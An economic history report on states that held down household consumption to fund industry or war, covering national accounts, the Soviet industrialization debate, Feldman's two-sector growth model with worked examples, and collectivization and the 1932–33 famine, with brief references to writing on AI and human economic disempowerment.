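# Economies that grew while suppressing household consumption

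## What it means to suppress household consumption

In the twentieth century, several states directed growing output towards factories, weapons, exports or the repayment of foreign debt, and held back what their own households could buy. The Soviet Union did this from the late 1920s, Nazi Germany in the years before the Second World War, and most of the large belligerents during it. Communist governments in eastern Europe and North Korea did it after the war. In East Asia, governments held consumption back while living standards rose quickly. These cases bear on whether production can grow for decades to serve a state or the owners of firms rather than consumers. Some writers on AI also take up this question. Mao's *Beyond AI Taking Jobs* says that investment and government spending drove growth for a time in the United States, the Soviet Union and China. It holds that such phases ultimately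 end, but argues that AI could remove this limit by replacing human consumers.

### The parts of GDP

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything that a country produces in a year for final use. One way to calculate it is to add up what each group of buyers spends:

GDP = household consumption + investment + government purchases + net exports

This is an identity, so its two sides are equal by definition. CORE Econ's textbook unit *Aggregate demand and the multiplier model* explains what belongs under each heading. Some items are not classified where a newcomer would expect.

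Household consumption is what households spend on goods and services, from food and rent to durable goods such as cars and refrigerators. The household consumption share is this spending as a percentage of GDP. CORE Econ's averages for 2010–2019 show a share of 37.0% in China, compared with 53.5% in Germany and 67.9% in the United States. Two other rich countries, Japan and the United Kingdom, fall between Germany and the United States.

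Investment is spending by firms and government on new equipment and buildings, plus all new housing, even a flat that a family buys to live in. A housing boom can therefore lower the consumption share even though it benefits households. Investment also includes the change in inventories, the goods that firms have made but not yet sold, so an unsold lathe adds to GDP in the year it is made. The investment rate is the share of GDP that goes into new productive capital, but published figures for it require some care because modern accounts also count much defence equipment as investment.

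Government purchases cover the wages of civil servants, soldiers and teachers and the goods that public offices use. They exclude pensions and unemployment benefits because the government only transfers that money. It enters GDP when the recipients spend it, usually as household consumption.

Net exports are exports minus imports. Exports count toward a country's output because the country made them, even though foreigners use them. Statisticians subtract imports because spending by households, firms and government includes foreign goods, which the country did not make.

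Final consumption excludes what firms buy to produce something else. Under Eurostat's *Expenditure approach* (2021), only households, the non-profit bodies that serve them and governments have final consumption, while corporations have intermediate consumption. The flour a bakery buys, for example, is not counted separately because the price of the bread already includes it.

Moving two terms across the identity gives the constraint that planners faced:

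GDP − household consumption − government purchases = investment + net exports

A country's saving is the output that neither households nor the government use up (leaving aside income from abroad), and it equals investment plus net exports. A state that wants more factories must therefore either raise saving or import more than it exports and borrow the difference from foreigners. If foreigners will not lend, investment can take a larger share of GDP only if household consumption or government purchases take a smaller one. Repaying old loans tightens the constraint further, since the country must then export more than it imports.

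Households use free schooling and health care, but these count as government purchases because the accounts sort spending by who pays. Under CORE Econ's definitions, an operation covered by Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, counts as household consumption because Medicare is a transfer to households. The same operation in a British public hospital counts as a government purchase. This makes the household consumption share lower in Britain, even though the patient is equally well served.

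Where a state ran free clinics and schools, the household consumption share alone understates what households received. The OECD distinguishes what households spend from what they acquire, which also includes "social transfers in kind", the goods and services that governments and non-profit bodies provide free or nearly so. Statistics Netherlands' *Actual individual consumption* describes the resulting total, which adds most public spending on health care, education and social protection to what households buy for themselves. This total is still an imperfect measure of what households received. CORE Econ notes that accountants value most public services at what they cost to provide, chiefly wages, so a badly run clinic adds as much to the total as a good one with the same payroll.

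### Four claims about consumption

"The government suppressed consumption" can mean at least four things:

1. Consumption per head fell.
2. Consumption fell as a share of GDP.
3. Consumption grew more slowly than output.
4. Consumption was lower than it would have been under another feasible policy.

People who disagree about a case are often defending different items on this list. An example shows how much those items can differ. Households consume 80 of an economy's output of 100. Over ten years, the government pushes the consumption share down to 55%, while the population grows 2% a year. The table shows the outcome for two rates of output growth.

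| | Start | After ten years at 8% growth | After ten years at 5% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 216 | 163 |
| Consumption share | 80% | 55% | 55% |
| Household consumption | 80 | 119 | 90 |
| Population (start = 100) | 100 | 122 | 122 |
| Consumption per head (start = 100) | 100 | 122 | 92 |

At 8% annual growth in output, the average person ends up consuming about 22% more than at the start, even though consumption's share of output has fallen by 25 points. With the same fall in the share but 5% growth, the average person ends up consuming about 8% less. Consumption per person stays level when growth is just under 6% a year. We therefore can't tell from a falling share whether people became poorer unless we also know how fast output and population grew. Historians dispute whether consumption per person rose or fell in the Soviet Union in the 1930s.

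Comparing only the first year with the last can also miss years in which households consumed less than before. Suppose that growth is 8% throughout but the government cuts the consumption share to 55% in the first year and holds it there. Consumption per head falls by 27% at once and passes its old level only in the seventh year, yet the figures for year ten are the same as in the table.

Claims 2 and 3 are equivalent when everything is measured in a single set of prices, but one can hold without the other when relative prices change. Suppose an economy makes 50 units of consumer goods (goods that households use) and 50 units of producer goods (goods used to make other goods, such as machines and steel), each at a price of 1. Output of consumer goods then rises by 20% to 60 units, and output of producer goods by 80% to 90 units. At the old prices, the consumption share has fallen from 50%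 to 40%. But if the price of consumer goods has risen by half and the price of producer goods has not changed, both kinds of goods are worth 90 in total, so the consumption share at current prices is still 50%. A government that lets consumer prices rise faster than producer prices can therefore sharply restrict household consumption without lowering its share at current prices.

Claim 4 is the hardest to establish, because it compares what happened with what would have happened without the policy. In the example with 8% growth, households consume 119 in the tenth year. Had they kept their 80% share and had output grown just as fast, they would have consumed 173. But that comparison is unfair to the government, since the extra investment presumably produced some of the growth. If growth without it had been 5%, households would have consumed 130, so the policy left them poorer even after ten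 years. If growth without it had been 4%, they would have consumed 118, roughly the same as with the policy. Whether the policy made households poorer therefore depends almost entirely on how much growth the extra investment produced, and economists disagree about that for most historical cases.

In this report, suppressing household consumption means using policy to keep it below what households would choose to consume out of the income their output generates. Consumption can still rise throughout. Voluntary saving does not count as suppression, even if families save a third of their income and the consumption share is low as a result. Whether saving is voluntary is sometimes a matter of judgement, as when a family saves because the state offers no pension or cover for illness.

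### Instruments

Governments have held consumption down in several ways, and usually combined them:

- Low farm prices: the state buys grain from peasants for less than it is worth and keeps the difference.
- Wage control: pay rises more slowly than what workers produce.
- Taxes, which fall hardest on households when the government puts them on everyday goods.
- Rationing: a household may buy only a fixed quantity, however much money it has.
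- Shortage: goods at the official price run out before buyers' money does.
- Cheap credit for firms: banks pay savers little interest so that they can lend to industry at low rates.
- Import limits: the government reserves foreign currency for machines and keeps foreign consumer goods out.

Low farm prices and wage controls reduce income before households receive it, so peasants and workers never get the full value of what they produce. Taking output from a group in this way, usually from peasants, to fund other uses is called surplus extraction. Several of the other instruments produce forced saving, which is income that households cannot spend because of taxes, rationing, shortages, compulsory bonds or prices that rise faster than wages. The choice of instrument makes little difference to the national accounts, since each one frees output for investment, weapons or export. It matters a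 good deal to households, because taxes leave them with no claim to the money. A worker who had to buy a government bond, or whose savings pile up because the shops are empty, may still spend that money one day, unless inflation or the government cancels the claim first.

Low wages and cheap loans leave money with the owners of firms, whether those owners are private or the state. Private owners can reinvest it in new factories and equipment for years.

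### Consumer sovereignty and consumer choice

Rothenberg's encyclopedia article *Consumer Sovereignty* separates two ideas that people tend to confuse. Consumer sovereignty, a term the economist W. H. Hutt coined in 1936, means that buyers' choices decide what the economy produces. Consumer choice, which Rothenberg calls "freedom of choice", is the freedom to buy what one likes from the goods already on the shelf. In his terms, sovereignty concerns the ends of economic activity and choice concerns the means. A full shop therefore does not prove that an economy produces for its consumers.

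Consumers' freedom to choose among goods and their influence over what is produced can each exist without the other. Rothenberg imagines an authority that sets production goals without regard to what consumers want, then sells the output at prices that clear the market. It might assign a tenth of the steel to bicycles and the rest to tanks, and price the bicycles so that they all sell and nobody queues. Customers are free to buy a bicycle, a coat or neither. In a market economy, a high bicycle price would lead producers to shift steel into bicycles. Here it only brings the treasury more revenue, and the plan determines next year's bicycle output. Conversely, an authority could use questionnaires or votes to find out what people want and produce it without any market.

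Economists who study Soviet-type economies use the term "planners' preferences" for whatever takes the consumer's place. Ericson's *Planners' Preferences* traces the term to Abram Bergson's 1961 study of Soviet national income, which used it for the aims of the Communist Party leadership. In principle, these aims could include collective goods that no single buyer would pay for, such as a cleaner river. Ericson writes that in practice they largely reflected the interests of the dictator or the later ruling elite, when they were not just a rationale supplied after the decision. This last possibility makes it hard to call a planned economy efficient by its planners' own standards, because every plan satisfies preferences that are inferred from the plan itself.

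War makes the distinction harder to apply. Rothenberg argues that rationing and price control can be consistent with consumer sovereignty, even though they appear to abolish it. He reasons that people who want their society to survive need someone to coordinate the effort, and the government then acts as their agent, much as a doctor decides on a patient's behalf. In his view, this holds only if the political system is truly representative. The argument has some force for Britain or the United States in 1942, but none for Nazi Germany or Stalin's Soviet Union, where households could not remove the government.

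### The consumption floor

Even rulers who care little about consumers can cut consumption only so far before they lose output, soldiers or power. That level is the consumption floor. Underfed workers produce less or walk off the job, recruits who grew up hungry fail the medical examination, and crowds that cannot afford bread sometimes bring governments down.

The floor can be well above subsistence if people revolt over the loss of something they have come to expect. It can also be below subsistence for part of the population, because a government with enough police can let one region or class starve while it feeds the army and the workers in key industries. There is no reason to expect the floor to be the same in every country, or in the same country in war and in peace.

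*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) takes as a premise that economies and states have so far always relied on human participation, and that those that failed to support basic human needs eventually collapsed. It does not go through cases or specify how long collapse takes. If it takes forty years, the prospect of collapse gives little protection to the people whose needs go unmet in the meantime.

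## The Soviet debate on paying for industry and Feldman's growth model, 1923–1928

By the mid-1920s every faction of the Soviet Communist Party wanted to industrialize the country, where most people still farmed. The factions disagreed about how fast to go, how much of the cost peasants should bear and which factories to build first, and they could still do so in print. Nicolas Spulber, an economist who collected the main papers, notes in his preface to *Foundations of Soviet Strategy for Economic Growth* (1964) that rival journals and ministries published opposing views, and that many non-Communist specialists joined in. As a result, the arguments against forcing the pace survive in the writings of people who also wanted industry.

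### The New Economic Policy and the scissors crisis

During the civil war the government had taken grain from peasants by force. In 1921, under the New Economic Policy (NEP), it replaced these seizures with a tax and let peasants sell whatever they had left. The state kept large-scale industry, the banks and foreign trade, while small private households continued to do the farming. To feed the towns and earn foreign currency, the state now had to buy grain from peasants who could refuse to sell.

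Peasants sold grain to buy cloth, nails, kerosene and tools, so how much they sold depended on how much a sack of grain could buy. In 1922 relative prices favoured them and they sowed more land. In the summer of 1923 industrial prices rose sharply while farm prices fell. On a graph the two price lines looked like the open blades of scissors, which gave the scissors crisis its name. Spulber (1964), in *Strategies of Economic Development*, writes that the gap stirred up the peasantry and threatened the supply of grain to the towns and raw materials to industry.

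Politicians drew opposite conclusions from these prices. Leon Trotsky and the party's Left thought industry was recovering too slowly because its equipment was obsolete and nobody coordinated its factories. They wanted high industrial prices, large subsidies for new equipment and central planning. Their opponents, then the majority, accused state firms of limiting output to charge more, as monopolists do. In January 1924 a party conference condemned the price rises, and the leadership lowered industrial prices and let farm prices rise.

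Lower prices did not end the shortage of cloth and other manufactured consumer goods, known at the time as the "goods famine", and it looked likely to get worse. Until then industry had grown mostly by restarting idle plant, which takes much less capital than building from nothing. According to Felix Dzerzhinsky, who ran the Supreme Economic Council, industry had used up all the capital inherited from its former owners by the end of 1925. It now needed new factories, and somebody had to pay for them. In *Notes of an Economist* (1928), Nikolai Bukharin, the main theorist of what became the party's Right, compared restarting old plant and building new factories to repairing a bridge and building one.

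### Preobrazhensky's primitive socialist accumulation

Evgeny Preobrazhensky, the leading economist of the Left, answered that peasants would have to pay. His paper *On Primary Socialist Accumulation* starts from Marx's argument that large-scale capitalist production could not begin until some people had amassed enough capital, which they did partly by dispossessing small landowners. Preobrazhensky thought that a socialist state in a backward country faced a similar problem. Its industry was too small to finance the growth it needed, so it would have to draw on the output of small private producers. He called this primitive socialist accumulation, and argued that the more backward the country, the more its industry would have to take from these producers.

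The state could extract a surplus from the peasants either through taxes or through "unequal exchange", using its control of industrial prices to turn the terms of trade against the village. Suppose a bolt of cloth takes a state mill ten hours of work and a sack of grain takes a peasant ten hours. If the state charges two sacks for each bolt, it gets twenty hours of work for ten, which extracts a surplus just as a tax would.

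Preobrazhensky developed the case in *The New Economics* (1926). He wanted the state to put most investment into producer goods, because cheaper machines would eventually make consumer goods cheaper. Peasant demand mattered little to him, since the state's own need for machines was practically unlimited. In Spulber's reading, this phase was to last until Soviet industry matched the productivity of the most advanced capitalist country, which would take decades.

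The scheme's main problem is that peasants could respond by selling less. Suppose they sell 100 sacks of grain for 100 bolts of cloth, and the state then doubles the price of cloth. If they still sell 100 sacks, they receive only 50 bolts, and the state has 50 more to use elsewhere. If they cut their sales to 60 sacks, the state hands over just 30 bolts, but the towns get 40 fewer sacks. If the state is short of bread for its factory workers rather than cloth, the higher price has left it worse off.

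The American economist Evsey Domar later treated peasant agriculture as a foreign country with which state industry traded, and asked how the government should deal with it to maximize industrial output (Boianovsky 2022, *Domar, the West and Russian economics*). A monopolist gains from raising its price only up to a point, which depends on how easily buyers can do without the product. Peasants could do without factory cloth for quite a long time, because they could eat their grain or feed it to animals instead of selling it. Unequal exchange therefore works best when peasants cannot hold grain back, and forced collectivization from 1929 largely ended their freedom to withhold it.

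Some of Preobrazhensky's technical premises were also weak. He claimed that small-scale production wastes capital because it ties up resources for longer. Spulber points out in his notes to *Soviet Strategy for Economic Growth* that small producers do not always need more equipment or larger stocks per unit of output than big ones.

### Bukharin's reply

Bukharin accepted that industry would need some of the peasants' savings, but he denied that taking as much as possible immediately would make industry grow fastest. He argued that if the state took less at first, peasants could invest more in their farms, and a richer countryside would later buy more from industry and yield more revenue.

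Bukharin's argument depended on trade between town and village. Factories needed cotton, hides, wool and flax from the farms, and the state needed grain to export to pay for foreign machines. Farms needed cloth and ploughs in return. A cut in farm output would therefore leave industry short of both raw materials and imports. Bukharin thought that state firms could afford to charge less if they cut waste and stopped abusing their monopoly, and that a faster turnover of goods would raise total profits even at lower prices. From about 1925 he wanted heavy industry to grow alongside light industry, partly so that it could supply farm machinery, and a party conference adopted this line in November 1926.

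Taking less from farms can eventually bring the state more, depending on how long it can wait. In an invented example, one government takes a fifth of farm output each year, leaving enough behind for output to grow by 5% a year from a starting level of 100. Another takes 30 a year from the same starting output, which then stagnates. The first government's annual take is larger from the tenth year onwards, but its total take doesn't overtake the second's until the seventeenth. Soviet leaders who expected a war within ten years therefore had some reason to prefer the second policy, even if Bukharin was right about the countryside.

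Even with a patient leadership, peasant demand could make industry grow only if industry had the capacity to respond, and by 1925 it was running out of usable equipment. A peasant with more money and nothing to buy has no reason to bring more grain to market. Lower taxes and higher grain prices could therefore worsen the goods famine until new mills opened. Bukharin needed the mills before he could get the grain to pay for them, unless foreigners lent the money or the state found something else to export.

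### Shanin's case for farms and exports first

The economist Lev Shanin went further than Bukharin. In an article of November 1925, which Spulber included in *Foundations of Soviet Strategy for Economic Growth*, he argued that heavy industry was causing the goods famine. When a factory hires workers and buys raw materials, it gives workers and peasants money to spend on clothes and shoes. A shoe factory's output helps meet that demand, but a girder factory adds to the demand without producing any shoes. More investment in heavy industry would therefore worsen the shortage, even though output was growing.

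Shanin noted that the state planned to invest about 900 million roubles in industry in 1925/26, with 575 million for heavy industry and a little over 300 million for light industry. He wanted to reverse this priority and argued that the state should build grain elevators, refrigeration plants and bacon factories, export farm products and use the proceeds to import machines. It should expand heavy industry broadly only after light industry had built up enough stocks of consumer goods to absorb the extra demand. He set an export target of 1.3 to 1.5 billion roubles for 1926/27, compared with 800 million to one billion in the existing programme for that year.

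Spulber reports that Shanin also argued from compound interest, assuming that capital earned 15% in agriculture and 6% in industry. At those rates, a hundred roubles left in agriculture would grow to 152 in three years, while the same sum moved into industry would reach 119. Industry would end up with more capital if the state let agriculture accumulate it first and transferred it later.

This calculation omits the fact that the 152 roubles belong to peasants. To use them for industry, the state must tax the peasants or trade with them on unequal terms, so it still faces Preobrazhensky's problem three years later. The calculation also sets no date for the transfer. As long as agriculture earns more than industry, waiting another year leaves more to transfer. Returns in agriculture would presumably fall as peasants invested more, but Shanin's example keeps them at 15%. Bukharin, who shared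 some of Shanin's assumptions, rejected this indefinite postponement. Relying on exports also tied industrialization to foreign demand for Soviet farm products, at a time when many in the party considered dependence on capitalist countries a danger in itself.

The leadership had condemned Preobrazhensky's ideas when he first put them forward. By the end of 1928, Joseph Stalin had defeated the Left, was turning on the Right, and was calling for "the maximum capital investment in industry", above all in producer goods. Spulber attributes the reversal to the country's isolation, fear of a growing class of richer peasants, and the difficulty of getting peasants to sell enough grain. Although Stalin's government had adopted Preobrazhensky's priorities, it suppressed *The New Economics* and shot him in 1937.

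### Feldman's model

While the politicians were settling the matter, Grigory Feldman, an electrical engineer at the State Planning Committee (Gosplan), tried to work out mathematically how a bigger machine industry would affect consumption. He published *National Income and Its Growth* (1928) as part of a report to the commission preparing a long-term plan. He said his main aim was to find out how much the masses could consume, and how fast that amount could grow, under different economic structures.

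Spechler, in *Feldman, Grigory Alexandrovich*, writes that planners based a first draft of the long-term plan on the report, but its targets proved too optimistic. Critics then attacked Feldman for his views and his use of mathematics, and his career never recovered. He apparently spent several years in labour camps before his release in 1953. Economists knew little of his work until Domar restated it in 1957. Ellman (2018), in *Fel'dman, Grigorii Alexandrovich*, calls him the father of the "heavy industry first" strategy.

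Feldman divided the economy into two sectors. One produces the goods that add to the country's productive capital, and the other sustains consumption. Each has its own equipment, which cannot move to the other. He pointed out that nobody can weave cloth with a rolling mill. Planners can, however, choose which sector will get new equipment before they have it made, and this choice is the only thing they control in the model.

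In Domar's version, I is the yearly output of producer goods and C the yearly output of consumer goods. V1 is the capital the producer-goods sector needs for each unit of yearly output, and V2 is the same figure for consumer goods. If V1 is 4, the country must install 4 units of machines to raise yearly machine output by 1 unit. The planner puts a share g of new producer goods into the producer-goods sector and the rest, 1 − g, into consumer-goods industries.

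Capital in the producer-goods sector grows by g·I a year. Each V1 units of that capital yield one more unit of yearly output, so output grows at the rate

dI/dt = (g/V1)·I

A quantity that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially. Starting from I0, producer-goods output after t years is

I(t) = I0·exp(g·t/V1)

The consumer-goods industries receive (1 − g)·I a year in new capital, so their output rises at the rate

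dC/dt = ((1 − g)/V2)·I0·exp(g·t/V1)

Adding up these increases from year 0 to year t, which means integrating, gives consumption:

C(t) = C0 + ((1 − g)/g)·(V1/V2)·I0·(exp(g·t/V1) − 1)

The planner's choice of g affects this last equation in two ways. A higher g makes the fraction (1 − g)/g smaller, so households get a smaller part of the new machines. It also makes the exponential term grow faster, so there are more machines to divide. The smaller fraction dominates in the early years, but the exponential term later outweighs it for any g below 1. If g is 0, producer-goods output never grows and consumption rises by I0/V2 each year.

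### A worked example

An example economy starts with an output of 100, made up of 80 in consumer goods and 20 in producer goods, and V1 and V2 both equal 4. The consumption share here is consumer goods as a percentage of all output, since the model has no government purchases or foreign trade.

| Share reinvested in producer goods (g) | Growth rate of producer-goods output | Consumption after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Consumption share after 20 years |
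|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 105 | 130 | 180 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 5% | 103 | 132 | 217 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 97 | 130 | 304 | 55% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 89 | 112 | 348 | 24% |
| 1 | 25% | 80 | 80 | 80 | 3% |

At g = 0.2, both sectors grow at 5% and the consumption share stays at 80%. If a planner raises g to 0.8, annual consumption stays below that path for a little over fourteen years, and households' total consumption since the start takes about nineteen years to catch up. Middle-aged people would bear most of the loss and see few of the gains.

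The model leaves out population growth, so consumption per person can fall even though total consumption never falls in any row of the table. A government could point to the total and claim that it had taken nothing from anyone. If the population grows by 2% a year and g is 1, each person consumes a third less after twenty years, because the output of consumer goods stays at 80 units. Over the same period, the output of producer goods rises from 20 to almost 3,000, which brings total output to about thirty times its starting level.

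Feldman assumed more productive capital than in this example. In one of his cases, each rouble of capital yields 0.485 roubles of output a year in both sectors. If the producer-goods sector has a fifth as much capital as the consumer-goods sector, the economy can grow steadily at 8.1% a year. If it has half as much, growth can reach 16.2%. The economy cannot grow faster than producer-goods capital can reproduce itself, and Feldman noted that once producer-goods capital is twice as large as consumer-goods capital, raising the ratio further adds little to growth.

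Feldman wanted planners first to get more out of existing equipment, for example by running several shifts, and ranked enlarging the producer-goods sector last among his three measures. In his rough example, doubling growth by running consumer-goods industries harder takes extra capital worth 1.6% of what those industries already have, compared with 30% if planners enlarge the producer-goods sector instead. The comparison makes running industries harder look better than it is, because factories would have to get more output from their equipment every year to keep growth at the higher rate, and Feldman conceded that there was a limit to this.

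### The assumptions

Feldman assumed that industry could find as many workers as it wanted. At g = 0.8, total output after twenty years is more than fourteen times its starting level, so if output per worker is unchanged, the economy needs more than fourteen times as many workers. Consumption only a little more than quadruples, so consumption per worker falls by 70%. To keep workers at their original standard of living, output per worker would have to more than triple.

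Domar considered the treatment of labour the model's one basic defect. Boianovsky reports his objection that even a country with unlimited labour has to feed, clothe and house the people it hires. In Feldman's equations, production does not depend on consumption. Domar pointed out that this leaves out people's ability and incentive to work and their "willingness to obey", which are much the same things that set a consumption floor.

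A minimum level of consumption limits g. Suppose that each unit of output, of either kind, requires workers who must consume at least 0.6 units of consumer goods. The consumption share then cannot fall below 60%. When V1 and V2 are equal, this share moves over time towards 1 − g, so a planner cannot keep g above 0.4 indefinitely. Producer-goods output then grows by at most 10% a year, compared with the 25% that the model allows without a minimum. Rising productivity would loosen the limit because each unit of output would require fewer workers.

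The reserve of rural labour does not remove this difficulty. A peasant who moves to a factory was already eating in the village, so the country as a whole may not need more food. But his share of the grain has to reach the town, and his relatives may prefer to eat it, so the state must still bargain with the peasants or coerce them.

The absence of foreign trade from the model matters just as much, because it makes domestic machine-building indispensable. In a closed economy with few machine works, families that save more cannot raise investment, because the grain they don't eat cannot be turned into machines. An economy that trades can export the grain and import the machines, as Shanin proposed. The closed model suited a country that expected foreigners to refuse it loans or markets, but it overstates the need for heavy industry wherever exporters can sell more grain or textiles without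 driving down the price. Spechler lists foreign exchange, food and skilled labour as scarcities that Feldman overlooked.

Feldman dealt with wear and tear partly by counting the upkeep of consumer-goods industries as part of the consumer-goods sector, so that sector could in principle keep going without new machines. He examined obsolescence separately, then left it out when he turned to growing consumption. Domar's simple version has no depreciation, and adding some changes the results considerably. If 5% of capital wears out every year and replacements come out of producer-goods output, then at g = 0.2 the new machines just cover what wears out and nothing grows. At g = 0.8, which only slowed the rise in consumption when there was no depreciation, consumption now falls from 80 to 67 after eight years and does not regain its old level until the fifteenth year. After twenty years it stands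 at 128, compared with 348 in the table.

The rule that capital cannot move between sectors is realistic for looms and rolling mills, but less so for power stations, railways and coal mines, which serve both sectors. If planners can move some capital, they can cut or restore consumption faster than the model allows. The model also assumes too much flexibility within the producer-goods sector, because it lets factories switch at no cost from making machines for steelworks to making machines for shoe factories. Households get the higher consumption they waited for only if engineers can make that switch.

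The calculation also assumes that capital stays equally productive however much of it the state installs. If waste and bad planning double both V1 and V2, every time span in the example doubles. The path with g = 0.8 then takes about twenty-nine years to overtake the one with g = 0.2, instead of a little over fourteen.

The model still has some use for a country that has few machine works and cannot easily import. P. C. Mahalanobis, who advised on planning in India, independently published a brief version in 1953, and economists sometimes name the model after Feldman, Domar and Mahalanobis. Robert Allen later based simulations of Soviet growth on Feldman's approach.

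### Why a planner would ever lower g

Feldman expected heavy industry's priority to end. He accepted "production for its own sake" in a socialist economy only as a temporary way to prepare for faster growth in consumption. But his equations do not set an end date, and one is hard to determine.

Suppose a planner wants consumption to be as high as possible in year 20 and does not care about the years before it. The best plan in the example is to set g at 1 for sixteen years, then at 0 for the last four. Consumption stays at 80 until year 16 and reaches 1,172 in year 20. In general, the switch should come V1 years before the target date, so moving the target to year 30 moves the switch to year 26. A leadership that always plans twenty years ahead and revises its plan every year will therefore never make the switch, even if it wants people to be rich eventually. Shanin's advice to leave capital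 in agriculture leads to the same endless postponement.

The planner has a reason to lower g earlier if consumption in the meantime also counts. People alive now may not live to see year 20, and a pair of shoes is worth more to a family with none than to one with ten. These are judgements about whose consumption matters and when, so the leadership has to supply them. A leadership that wants steel for its own sake, or for weapons, may have no reason to lower g earlier.

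A shortage of buyers would not force the change either, because in Feldman's planned economy the state orders the machines itself. The Russian economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky had argued in the 1890s that even a capitalist economy could find a market for its output however low consumption fell, as long as its branches grew in the right proportions. According to Boianovsky, Domar thought that such an economy could still accumulate too much capital, but he agreed that consumption is not the purpose of all production, since much investment in a growing economy serves further investment. A lack of food, labour or replacement parts could stop the process in Feldman's economy, as could people refusing to go on working for so little.

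## Collectivization and forced grain deliveries, 1928–1933

Between 1928 and 1933, Stalin's government took away peasants' freedom to refuse to sell grain, first by seizing their grain and then by taking control of their farms.

### From the grain crisis to the collective farm

The state helped cause the grain shortage of 1927–28 by lowering the price it paid for grain in 1926/27, which made it more profitable for peasants to raise animals or grow industrial crops. Harrison (1980), in *Why Did NEP Fail?*, considers the goods famine (the shortage of manufactured goods) a more immediate cause, and notes that higher grain prices in autumn 1928 only worsened it.

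In 1928 Stalin blamed small farms for the shortage of grain on the market. He claimed that they sold only 11% of their output, and that half as much grain reached the market as before the First World War. Harrison accepts that grain sales may have halved, but points out that farming was doing well. Peasants were eating better, their herds were growing by 3–4% a year, and they had doubled the area under industrial crops.

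According to Harrison (1996), in *Soviet Agriculture and Industrialisation*, officials in the Urals and western Siberia began taking grain by force in spring 1928. In July Stalin decided to exact a "temporary tribute" from agriculture, and by June 1929 the government had extended the coercion to the whole country and written it into criminal law.

Under the First Five-Year Plan, adopted in April 1929, collective farms were to include 18–20% of peasant households by 1932/33. In December the leadership launched an all-out drive instead, and within three months more than half of all peasant farms had joined. After a short retreat in 1930 it resumed the campaign, and by 1936 only a tenth of households remained outside. To break resistance, the government confiscated the property of the better-off peasants, whom it called kulaks, and sent 381,000 families into exile or labour camps.

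### Deliveries and the turnover tax

In the 1920s, peasants had fed themselves and their animals first and sold what was left. A collective farm had to sell the state its quota at a low fixed price before its members shared the remainder according to the work each had done. A bad harvest therefore reduced the villagers' food supply before it affected the towns. In 1927/28 and 1928/29, the state collected a little over 10 million tons of grain a year, and peasants kept more than 50 million. In 1931/32, it collected nearly 23 million tons from a much smaller harvest, leaving peasants with 33 million.

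The state then sold the food at far higher retail prices and took most of the difference as turnover tax. Suppose, with invented figures, that it pays a farm 10 roubles for a sack of grain, spends another 10 on milling, baking and transport, and sells the bread for 50. The remaining 30 roubles go to the treasury. Allen writes in *A Reassessment of the Soviet Industrial Revolution* that this revenue financed the investment boom. Compulsory deliveries removed the main problem with Preobrazhensky's unequal exchange, because the state could now hold the grain price down and still get the grain.

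The state still did not fully control food sales. Peasants with food to spare could sell it in town markets, which the government legalized in 1932, and scarcity made prices there extremely high. But most peasants had little or nothing to sell.

### Harvests and herds

The state's demand for grain also stripped the countryside of animal feed. Some animals starved, and peasants slaughtered others rather than hand them over to the collective. Harrison's figures show how quickly the herds shrank:

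| | 1928 | 1930 | 1931 | 1932 | 1933 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grain harvest (million tons) | 63 | 65 | 56 | 56 | 65 |
| Horses (millions, 1 January) | 32.1 | 31.0 | 27.0 | 21.7 | 17.3 |
| Cattle | 60.1 | 50.6 | 42.5 | 38.3 | 33.5 |
| Sheep | 107.0 | 93.3 | 68.1 | 47.6 | 37.3 |
| Pigs | 22.0 | 14.2 | 11.7 | 10.9 | 9.9 |

Horses pulled the ploughs, so farms with fewer of them could not finish their field work on time. Livestock had also been the peasants' reserve against a bad harvest, because they could eat or sell the animals. The harvest figures for 1931 and 1932 could be wrong by about 10% in either direction. For 1932 that is more than 5 million tons, about three times the grain the country exported from that harvest.

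### The famine of 1932–33

Deaths from starvation peaked in early 1933. Estimates for the whole country range from 5 to 10.8 million, because officials failed to register many deaths and nobody knows how many babies were born and died in those years. *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33* (Markevich, Naumenko and Qian, 2024) collects estimates of 2.6 to 3.9 million deaths in Ukraine and 1 to 1.5 million in Kazakhstan, where herders had lost the livestock they depended on. In January 1933 the government closed the borders of Ukraine and the North Caucasus to stop peasants from leaving.

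Officials had inflated the published harvest figures, so to find out whether Ukraine had enough food, Markevich and colleagues estimated the harvest from the amount of grain the state collected and a secret planning report on what share of the crop this was. For Ukraine in 1932, a collection of 4.2 million tons at about 46% of the crop implies a harvest of 9.1 million tons, down from 23.2 million in 1930. The method assumes that the reported share changed with the harvest and not with officials' ability to collect grain.

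After the state collected grain, rural Ukraine had about 0.5 kg per person per day, compared with an estimated need of 0.778 kg. If the state had taken nothing, rural Ukraine would have had 1.01 kg per person. Sharing the harvest equally among everyone in Ukraine, including the towns, would have given each person 0.79 kg. That is barely above the estimated need, and the calculation includes grain that farms needed for seed and ignores storage losses of perhaps 5%. But the estimate of need comes from Soviet guidelines for people doing heavy work, and people can survive on less. The evidence that Ukraine could have avoided mass starvation is therefore stronger than the evidence that it had plenty to eat.

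The study's second question is why so many more people died in Ukraine than in Russia. Officials did not record famine deaths by ethnicity, so Markevich and colleagues compared death rates in 19 provinces of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus. In simplified form, they estimated:

death rate = a × (Ukrainian share × famine year) + b × (grain per head × famine year) + other factors

The regression also accounts for each province's usual death rate, nationwide changes from year to year, and how urban the province was. If people died because their province grew too little grain, death rates should be higher where grain production was lower. If Ukrainians died at higher rates than others in equally productive provinces, death rates should rise with the Ukrainian share of the population. The estimate implies 51 more deaths per 1,000 people in a wholly Ukrainian province than in an otherwise similar one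 with no Ukrainians. Grain production had no clear relationship with famine deaths.

If a is set to zero, so that Ukrainians die at the same rate as everyone else, the equation predicts 0.12 million excess deaths in Ukraine instead of 1.51 million, a drop of 92%. Predicted excess deaths in the three republics together fall by 77%. The paper attributes these differences to anti-Ukrainian bias in policy. Government policy may also have caused some of the remaining deaths, because the state was taking grain from Russian peasants too.

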